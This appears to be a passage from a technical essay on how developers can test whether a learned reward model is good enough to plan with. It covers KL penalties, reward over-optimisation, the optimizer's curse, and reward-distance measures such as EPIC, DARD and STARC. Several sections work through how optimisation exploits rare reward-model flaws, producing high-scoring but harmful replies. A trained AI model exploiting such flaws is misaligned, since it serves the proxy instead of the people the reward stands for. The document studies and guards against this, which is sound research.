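Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalises departures from a reference model. Suppose the reward model correctly scores ordinary replies at 1, but scores a dangerous reply at 3 when its true value is 0. The reference model produces that reply once in a million times, so the average error is 0.000003. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the best policy multiplies the dangerous reply's odds by exp(20), or about 485 million, and produces it more than 99% of the time. Doubling the weight to 0.2 cuts this to about 2%. A strong penalty can therefore keep the dangerous reply rare, but the developer can't tell from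 the average error how strong the penalty has to be.

These results show that a bad reward function can pass the test, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. The likelihood depends on how the network generalises to replies it has rarely seen.

### Small errors about people, large errors in the reward

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that using a nearly correct model of how people behave can fail to keep ε small. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what someone does, so it needs an assumption about how people act on their preferences. One common assumption is that they always act optimally. Another is Boltzmann rationality, under which a person picks each action with probability proportional to exp(value/T).

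A Boltzmann-rational person with T = 1 who values one action 0.01 above another picks it 50.25% of the time. If they valued it 0.01 below the other, they would pick it 49.75% of the time. An observer would need tens of thousands of choices to tell these opposite preferences apart.

Skalse and Abate prove that we can't solve the problem by excluding small reward functions on the grounds that nobody cares about preferences so weak. Potential shaping can make rewards as large as we like without affecting behaviour, so two large reward functions can still differ only by a tiny, opposite preference. The theorem covers every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward.

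Wrong beliefs about the environment are just as damaging. In one of their examples, someone moves around a grid with a slippery floor. When they try to go right, they are equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose they dislike moving straight right (−1) but like both diagonal moves (2 each). Trying to go right is worth (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 on average, so they do it. An observer who thinks the floor isn't slippery concludes that they like moving straight right. On a floor that isn't slippery, a planner using that conclusion would move straight right, which the person dislikes.

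The problem can also arise on a less slippery floor. For a very wide class of behavioural models, Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the assumed transition probabilities or discount factor, however small, can lead to a reward function that ranks policies very differently from the true one. An error in T doesn't change the ranking, because it only rescales the inferred reward.

The theorems are worst-case results, so a single awkward reward function is enough to break a guarantee. A developer with good reason to think the true reward is simple could rule out many such functions. There is also some evidence that typical cases are milder. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large reward errors, but making the models more accurate reduced the errors.

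### Choosing from many options

Even if estimation errors average zero for every option, picking the option with the highest estimate introduces a bias. That option is more likely than the others to be overestimated, so it usually turns out worse than expected. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces figures for options that are all equally good. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is too high by 0.56 on average with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten.

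The option the planner picks has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. Since the best option's error averages zero, the chosen option's error averages zero or more.

The optimizer's curse weakens when one option is clearly better. The table gives results for three options whose true values are separated by equal steps. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects the last column, which was wrong in the original article. At a step of 1.0, for example, the overestimate is 0.54, not 0.22.

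| Step between true values | Chance of picking the best option | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 98% | 0.07 |

Overestimating the chosen option causes regret only when another option was better. If ten options are equally good, the planner gets less than it predicted but loses nothing by its choice. Overestimation leads to the wrong choice most easily when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose one option is known to be worth 1, and the alternatives are worth 0 but have estimates with a standard error of 1. With one alternative, the planner chooses wrongly 16% of the time. With ten, it does so 82% of the time, even though each estimate is as reliable as before.

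Errors that the options share do less harm. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, so the estimate for the chosen option is usually too high. If the errors always match, that estimate is right on average.

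A planner can correct for error in its estimates by moving each one towards the value expected beforehand. Suppose true values vary around 0 with a variance of 1. Option A has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 3, and option B has an estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 0.5. If the true values and errors are normally distributed, the corrected value is the estimate multiplied by 1/(1 + error variance), which gives 0.75 for A and 1.0 for B. B is the better choice, although its original estimate was half as high. If all the estimates were equally reliable, the correction would shrink them by the same factor, so the planner would choose the same option but expect less from it.

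Ben-Haim objects that the planner may not know the probabilities this correction needs. He proposes setting a minimum acceptable value and choosing the option whose estimate could be wrong by the most standard errors before the option falls below that minimum. With a minimum of 0, this favours B, whose estimate could be wrong by 2.1 standard errors, compared with 1.7 for A. With a minimum of 1, it favours A, with 1.2 standard errors compared with 0.7 for B. The method avoids assumptions about probability, but the developer has to choose the minimum.

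### When more optimisation makes things worse

A planner choosing among a language model's replies has far more than ten options. Suppose the quality of the replies and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. If we keep the highest-scoring reply, we should expect half of its score above the mean to come from quality and half from error. As we sample more replies, the score of the one we keep becomes more inflated, but its true quality also rises.

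Now suppose one reply in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model. Such a reply has a true quality of −3, but the reward model scores it above every ordinary reply. The table shows the average true quality of the reply we keep.

| Replies sampled | Normal errors only | With a rare exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | −1.05 |

With ten samples, the flaw has almost no effect. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one reply exploits it, and the result is worse than a single random reply. This rise and fall in quality is called reward over-optimisation. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it at OpenAI by using a large reward model in place of human judgment and training smaller ones on its labels. As they optimised harder against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score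 rose and then fell.

In 2025 experiments, Razin and colleagues found a similar decline with learned rewards, as did Matrenok and colleagues with a weak KL penalty. The score did not become increasingly inflated during the short training run in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, but a judge probably has fewer flaws to exploit when answers can be checked.

Whether a KL penalty can help also depends on how rare errors are distributed. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose a policy gives one kind of reply 0.1% of the time, while the reference model gives it once in a trillion times, and the two are otherwise the same. The KL divergence is only about 0.02. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error we would expect at that level of rarity is about 7, which adds 0.007 to the average reward.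 But if the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², the corresponding error is a million, which adds 1,000 to the average reward even though the replies are no better than before.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). With heavy-tailed errors, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the reference model, despite the KL penalty. With light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality, weakening the penalty makes the best policy more useful. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails. This is only partly reassuring because, as the exploit in the table shows, even a modest error does harm if it is large enough to make a bad reply outscore better ones.

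## How can one test whether a learned reward is good enough to plan with?

A developer who knew the true value of every outcome could check a learned reward by rescaling both sets of values so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, then comparing the values in between. For example, true values of 0, 40 and 100 become 0, 0.40 and 1, while their square roots become 0, 0.63 and 1. If a planner uses the square roots to choose between a guaranteed middle outcome and a gamble that yields either the best or the worst, it will choose wrongly whenever the chance of the best outcome is between 0.40 and 0.63.

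Developers rarely know the true values of the outcomes they care about, but they may know them on a practice task, and they can often ask people questions. Without either, they can still change the learned rewards a little and see whether the planner's choices change.

A common check is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch how the policy behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and point out that a correct reward may fail the check because training went badly, while a reward that is right only about the best option may pass.

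### Comparing a learned reward with the true one

When planning over many steps, potential shaping can make two rewards look quite different even though they lead to the same choices. Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance that ignores both shaping and scale. It converts each reward to a canonical form and then correlates the results.

Let m(s) be the average reward for a step that starts in state s, with the action and the next state picked at random, and let M be the average of m over all states. The canonical reward for a step from s to s′ is

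r(s, a, s′) + γ × m(s′) − m(s) − γ × M.

Suppose a robot moves between rooms A and B, the discount factor is 0.9, and the true reward is 1 for every step that ends in room B. The learned reward adds shaping to the true reward, with a potential of 10 in room B and 0 in room A.

| Step | True reward | Learned reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
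| B to A | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the learned reward, steps from A average 5 and steps from B average −5, so M is 0. The step from A to B becomes 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 = 0.5. The potential of room B lowers the reward of every step out of B by 10. Their average also falls by 10, so subtracting the average cancels the potential. The term γ × m(s′) cancels the potential for steps into B.

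EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of steps and converts it to a distance,

√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is 0 for a perfect correlation and 1 when the rewards are exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation.

Gleave and colleagues give an example of how testing a trained policy can fail to reveal an error in the reward. Two rewards for a three-by-three grid, called Path and Cliff, have the same best route if every move succeeds. If the floor is slippery, the best route under Cliff accepts a penalty of 1 to stay away from a square with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, so EPIC detects a difference that a rollout on the non-slippery grid would not show.

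A small EPIC distance limits the regret. If the planner finds the best policy for the learned reward, it loses at most

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ),

where K is the largest factor by which the best policy for either reward makes some step more often than the sample does. This limit is very loose. With 10 states and 4 actions, K can be as high as 400 even if the sample covers every step equally. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is then 64,000 times the distance times the size of the reward. If every reward is +1 or −1, no policy can lose more than 20, so the limit is uninformative unless the distance is below about 0.0003.

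The sample matters just as much in practice. Gleave and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true one in a simulated maze, using steps from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. They also trained policies on each reward. Training on the true reward led to a return of −5.2.

| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert steps | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
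|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, using states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage is a reward function designed to break the method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. It looks almost perfect on expert steps, and the error shows up only on the mixture. A developer should therefore sample widely, including the places a planner would go if the reward were wrong.

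#### Impossible steps

EPIC's averages include steps that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward's score for such a step is arbitrary because nothing like it appeared in training. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) introduced DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which replaces EPIC's random next states with ones that a model of the environment predicts.

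On a simulated robot arm, a reward learned from labels produced a return of 82.3, and one learned from comparisons produced 32.8. On steps from random actions, the EPIC distance to the true reward was smaller for the worse reward (0.165) than for the better one (0.182). The DARD distance ranked them correctly, with 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better one.

Those two DARD distances are close, but the returns are far apart. In the same paper's other environment, where an agent dodges bouncing balls, the distances were 0.110 and 0.028 but the returns were 10.8 and 12.0. So a developer can't use one threshold, such as 0.05, for every task. Wulfe and colleagues also warn against using DARD where neighbouring steps all have nearly the same reward, because noise dominates the comparison. The method also assumes that the environment will behave the same way after deployment.

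#### A distance that tracks regret

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that remove redistribution over successor states as well as shaping and scale. One of their canonical forms is

E[r(s, a, S′) + γ × V(S′)] − V(s),

where the average is over the next state S′, and V is the expected return from each state under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The result measures how much better an action is than the fixed policy's usual behaviour in that state. Dividing by the overall size of these numbers removes the scale.

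A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike in the given environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove that it limits regret from both sides. Let the range be the difference in true return between the best and worst policies. If a planner moves from one policy to another that the learned reward scores at least as high, it loses at most

U × range × distance,

where U is a constant for the environment. Another constant, L, gives a lower limit: for some pair of policies the loss really is at least L × range × distance. A large distance is therefore never a false alarm about the worst case.

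EPIC has neither property. Its limit depends on the size of the raw rewards instead of the gap between the best and worst policies, and potentials of 1,000 make the raw rewards huge even if that gap is 1. DARD can also give a nonzero distance between two rewards that agree on every possible step, because one term of its canonical form still uses some impossible steps.

To compare the methods, Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards for random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation between regret and the distance between two rewards was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. The choice of normalisation and distance mattered more than the canonical form. With one combination, the correlation for EPIC's canonical form fell to 0.052.

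STARC is harder to use on large tasks. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the correct distance is 0. The estimated distance between the true reward and its negative was 1.71. Sampling noise pushes every estimate up, so the estimates can be used to rank several rewards but not to show that any one is good enough.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that estimating V can take about as much computation as training a policy, which these distances were supposed to avoid. But the methods that need less computation require data covering most of the possible steps. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 pairs of a state and a next state, while an agent that moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo and colleagues add more averages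 to EPIC's canonical form so that it works better with such gaps in the data.

All these methods require a true reward, or at least a stand-in, such as a large reward model trained on far more data. EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the true reward. Even without a stand-in, the inequality implies that if two learned rewards are 0.3 apart, at least one is 0.15 or more from the true reward.

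### Measuring the gaps separately from the order

The distances above combine errors in order with errors in spacing. To measure spacing alone, Kaufmann and colleagues define the Pearson Distance Correlation. It is the correlation, across many pairs of outcomes, between the absolute gap in true utility and the absolute gap in learned utility. A value of 1 means the learned gaps are proportional to the true ones, possibly plus a constant, and 0 means the reward model has learned nothing about them. The correlations of 0.67 and 0.53 in Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations are values of this measure.

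Outcomes with true values of 0, 40 and 100 have gaps of 40, 60 and 100 between them. Taking square roots of the values changes the gaps to 6.3, 3.7 and 10. This preserves the order of the outcomes, but the correlation between the true gaps and the new ones is only 0.72. The correlation between the values themselves is 0.96, which would make the distortion seem much smaller.

The table compares four learned scales with the true one. The last column assumes that the planner chooses between the middle outcome and a gamble, and that every probability of winning the gamble is equally common.

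| Learned values for worst, middle, best | Pairs in the right order | Correlation of gaps | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 50, 100 | 100% | 0.94 | 10% |
| 0, 60, 100 | 100% | 0.79 | 20% |
| 0, 6.3, 10 | 100% | 0.72 | 23% |
| 100, 60, 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 100% |

The last row ranks the options in reverse order, but the sizes of the gaps between them are exactly right. Kaufmann and colleagues intend the measure to complement accuracy, so a developer needs to report both. In the first row, the correlation is 0.94 but one choice in ten is still wrong, so even a high figure should be read with caution.

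Real datasets don't contain true utilities, so a developer can compute the exact correlation between learned rewards and true utilities only in simulations or with a stand-in for the true utilities. The correlation also depends on which pairs the developer samples. If a disaster never appears in the sample, an error in its learned reward doesn't affect the correlation.

### Offering people new gambles

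Without a true reward to check against, the most direct test is to offer people gambles that the reward model didn't see in training and compare their choices with its expected values. In each test, people choose between a certain middle outcome and a gamble that yields either a better outcome or a worse one. The reward model predicts that they will switch to the gamble at the break-even probability, where the gamble's expected reward equals the middle outcome's reward. The developer offers gambles with winning chances above and below this probability to find where people actually switch. For a language model, people can compare a batch of five excellent and five terrible replies with a batch of ten middling ones, which lets them inspect the gamble without having to think about probabilities.

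The test reveals most when it uses gambles on which two plausible scales disagree. A scale of 0, 40 and 100 and a scale of their square roots disagree only when the chance of winning is between 40% and 63%. If all winning chances are equally common, the square-root scale therefore predicts 77% of an ideal person's choices correctly, even though it is badly distorted. Gambles with extreme chances reveal little, because nearly everyone takes a 95% chance of the best outcome and refuses a 5% chance, whichever scale is right.

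An even gamble is a good choice here. Suppose people take it 65% of the time if the middle outcome is worth 40, and 35% of the time if it is worth 63. About 30 independent answers are enough to tell which value is right with a 5% risk of error. Estimating a break-even probability to within a few points would take many more answers.

A mismatch may come from how the person responds to risk rather than from an error in the reward. Skalse and Abate note that most work on inferring rewards assumes people are neutral towards risk, although they often aren't. Someone who follows Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula switches at 46% for an outcome worth 40, so this could explain a difference of six points, but probably not one of 23. The test is least reliable for fairly good outcomes, where the formula's distortion is largest. For an outcome worth 65, the same person switches at about 85%, a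 gap of 20 points.

The developer should also repeat some questions in different words to measure how often people contradict themselves, because no reward model can be expected to agree with people much more often than they agree with themselves. If people's answers follow Allais's pattern, no set of utilities will fit them, and the developer has to decide whether the planner should copy the pattern or correct it.

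#### When a language model supplies the answers

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, so it matters whether the models' stated preferences obey expected utility. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, and fitted a utility to each outcome. They did the same for lotteries over those outcomes, then compared each lottery's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The two were closer in more capable models, including for some lotteries that described an uncertain situation without giving probabilities.

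This is directly relevant to reward models because the fitted utilities reflect how consistently a language model chose. Agreement therefore suggests that the model's consistency and its attitude to gambles lead to similar scales. Nobody has shown the same for people judging replies.

One reason for caution is that a capable model may recognise a lottery with stated probabilities as a textbook exercise and just calculate the average. The questions also forced a choice, so a model without a preference still had to name an option, and its answer could depend on which option came first. Averaging over both orders makes such a model look indifferent, when it may only be sensitive to the wording. Answers about imaginary outcomes also may not match what the model does in a real task.

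Even a perfect result would show only that the utilities are coherent. A judge that assigns three outcomes utilities of 0, 60 and 100 is just as coherent as one that assigns them 0, 40 and 100. A developer who wants the planner to act on people's values still has to compare the judge's choices between gambles with people's choices.

### Changing the numbers and planning again

A developer who has neither a true reward nor anyone to ask can still test how much the planner's decisions depend on the scale of the learned rewards. They can alter the rewards in ways that might be correct, rerun the planner and see which decisions change.

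A sensible first test is to double every reward and, if the number of steps is fixed, add a constant to each, which shouldn't change any decisions. If it does, the planner must be combining the reward with something on another scale, such as a KL penalty, a penalty on energy use or a limit on the size of rewards. The developer then has to set the relative weight deliberately before testing anything else.

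Next come changes to the shape. For values from 0 to 100, one simple family replaces u with

(u/100)^k.

The worst outcome stays at 0 and the best becomes 1. Values of k below 1 make the scale more concave and the planner more cautious, while values above 1 do the opposite. In the running example, the middle outcome becomes 0.4^k and the even gamble is worth 0.5, so the gamble stays best as long as k is above log 0.5/log 0.4, or about 0.76. The planner therefore still chooses the gamble when k is 0.8, but switches to the middle outcome when k is 0.5, which is a square root.

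A single decision shows little about a planner that makes thousands, so the next table assumes that the planner repeatedly chooses between the middle outcome and a gamble, with every probability of winning equally likely. The loss is the average reward the planner gives up by using one scale when the other is correct, on a reward range of 100.

| k | Middle outcome | Decisions that flip | Average loss |
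|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 23% | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 8% | 0.3 |
| 1.25 | 0.32 | 8% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 24% | 2.9 |

A report on the planner should include both columns. With k at 0.8, one decision in twelve changes, but the changes matter little because the options in those decisions are nearly tied. In a medical setting, only one decision in a thousand might change, but that change could put a patient's life at risk, so the developer should also read through the flips that involve the worst outcomes.

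For a language model, replanning means training again, which takes a lot of compute. An approximation that takes less is to sample replies from the reference model and weight each by exp(r/β), as in the formula for the best policy. For example, if three equally likely replies score 0, 0.4 and 1, and β is 0.5, replacing the scores with their square roots moves about 9% of the probability between replies. This percentage is used in place of the share of decisions that flip.

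#### Which changes to try

The power family is convenient, but the changes should reflect the ways this particular reward model could be wrong. Earlier sections suggest several candidates.

- If some labels are wrong, assume flip rates of 1%, 2% and 3% and widen the largest gaps accordingly.
- If the rewards come from comparisons within prompts, multiply the rewards for each topic by a different constant.
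- If a task can end early, move the zero of the scale up and down.
- If a disaster is possible, make it ten and a hundred times worse.
- If the developer can afford several reward models, train them on different samples of the data and plan with each.

The range of k should also be justified, because a planner passes easily if k runs only from 0.95 to 1.05, and almost any planner fails if k runs from 0.1 to 10. People's choices between gambles are the best guide to the range. If those choices put the middle outcome between 0.35 and 0.50, k should run from about 0.76 to 1.15.

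None of this reveals an error outside the family. No value of k changes the order of two replies, so the test cannot detect when the reward model ranks a useless reply first.

### Planning with a range of scales

Sometimes the evidence only narrows a reward to a range. Suppose it shows that the middle outcome is worth between 0.3 and 0.6, where the worst is worth 0 and the best 1. A planner choosing between the middle outcome and a gamble on the best or worst should take the middle outcome if the chance of the best is below 30%, and the gamble if it is above 60%. Between those thresholds, the evidence doesn't determine the choice. If all chances are equally common, this affects 30% of decisions.

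The developer can use the range to choose the next question. Asking whether people would accept a gamble with a 45% chance of winning cuts the range in half. But if the planner will only face gambles with winning chances above 70%, the developer can stop asking, even if the value of the middle outcome is still uncertain.

Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, show how to plan with such a range. They consider every utility function that fits the person's known choices between lotteries and general conditions such as risk aversion. Each answer from the person shrinks this set. The planner picks the option with the best worst case over the set. If the only condition is that better outcomes have higher utility, comparing two options across the whole set reduces to checking for stochastic dominance, which can serve as an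 early screen. Armbruster and Delage show how to solve these problems efficiently, using the choice of an investment portfolio as an example.

The meaning of "worst case" depends on how the planner measures it. The table applies four versions to the same range. One version uses the certainty equivalent of a gamble, which is the sure outcome that is exactly as good as the gamble. That version needs outcomes that lie on a continuous scale, such as sums of money.

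| What the planner looks for | Takes the gamble if the chance of the best is above |
|---|---|
| Highest worst-case utility, with worst at 0 and best at 1 | 30% |
| Smallest worst-case regret, on the same scale | 45% |
| Highest worst-case utility, with worst at 0 and middle at 1 | 60% |
| Highest worst-case certainty equivalent | 60% |

In the top row, the sure outcome might be worth as little as 0.3, so the planner prefers a gamble whose value is known to equal the chance of the best outcome. In the third row, the uncertainty is about the best outcome instead, which is worth between 1.67 and 3.33 times as much as the middle one. At 1.67, the gamble needs a 60% chance of the best outcome to match the middle one. Rescaling a single utility function doesn't change which option is best, but here the planner compares values across different functions, so the choice of which two outcomes to hold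 fixed can reverse the decision.

I would not call any of these rules the correct one, but certainty equivalents have the advantage that the answer doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of zero and unit.

Too much caution can also lead to worse choices. If the middle outcome is really worth 0.40, a planner that requires a 60% chance of success turns down every gamble with a chance between 40% and 60%. On a scale of 100, it loses up to 20 on a single choice, and 2 on average if all chances are equally common. A planner that used the midpoint of the range, 0.45, would lose only about 0.1 on average. The robust rule is therefore best kept for decisions where the worst outcome is serious and there is no time to ask anyone.

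### What does a benchmark score predict?

Developers most often judge a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, usually the share of prompts for which it scores the right reply highest. This tests only how the model orders replies. If one model values three replies at 0, 40 and 100, and another values them at the square roots of those numbers, both get the same accuracy, but planners that use them disagree on 23% of gambles.

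A high score is more informative about best-of-n sampling, which also depends only on order. Malik and colleagues, who released RewardBench 2 in 2025, reported that reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, and that scores on it correlated closely with downstream performance. But a good score did not guarantee good results from reinforcement learning, particularly if the reward model and the language model came from different base models.

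In Razin and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a perfectly accurate but compressed reward improved a language model more slowly than less accurate rewards did. Fewer studies have examined calibration. Thies and colleagues left the effect of poor calibration on trained models to future work, and better calibration made no visible difference to the policies in Zhou and Biyik's simulated tasks. So there is reasonable evidence that a better ranking helps, at least when the developer keeps the best of several replies, but hardly any evidence on whether more accurate distances between rewards help.

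Rare flaws also have little effect on accuracy. If one reply in 1,000 scores too high because of an error in the reward model, such replies appear in only 0.2% of random pairs, so they can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Yet in the earlier example, a flaw this rare made the highest-scoring of 1,000 replies worse, on average, than a random one.

### A procedure

The tests work best in combination, because the answers from one set the limits for the next.

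1. Decide how much loss is acceptable, in terms of outcomes that people understand, and list the decisions the planner will face.
2. Double the rewards and plan again. If any choice changes, find the other scale involved and fix the balance.
3. Check the order of outcomes on options that the planner itself produces, including the ones it rates highest. A benchmark can narrow the field of reward models first.
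4. Build a practice task with a known reward, or use a strong stand-in. Measure a STARC distance if the task is small enough, or DARD or EPIC on a wide mixture of steps if it isn't. For single replies, report the correlation of gaps together with accuracy.
5. Offer people gambles with winning chances near the planner's break-even probabilities, and turn their answers into a range for each important outcome.
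6. Vary the rewards within those ranges and plan again. Record the share of decisions that flip, the average loss and the worst single loss.
7. If the losses are acceptable, use the planner. Otherwise, ask more questions about the decisions that flipped, and leave those that stay open to a person or a cautious rule.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 6 whenever further training or a new environment changes the options the planner can reach.
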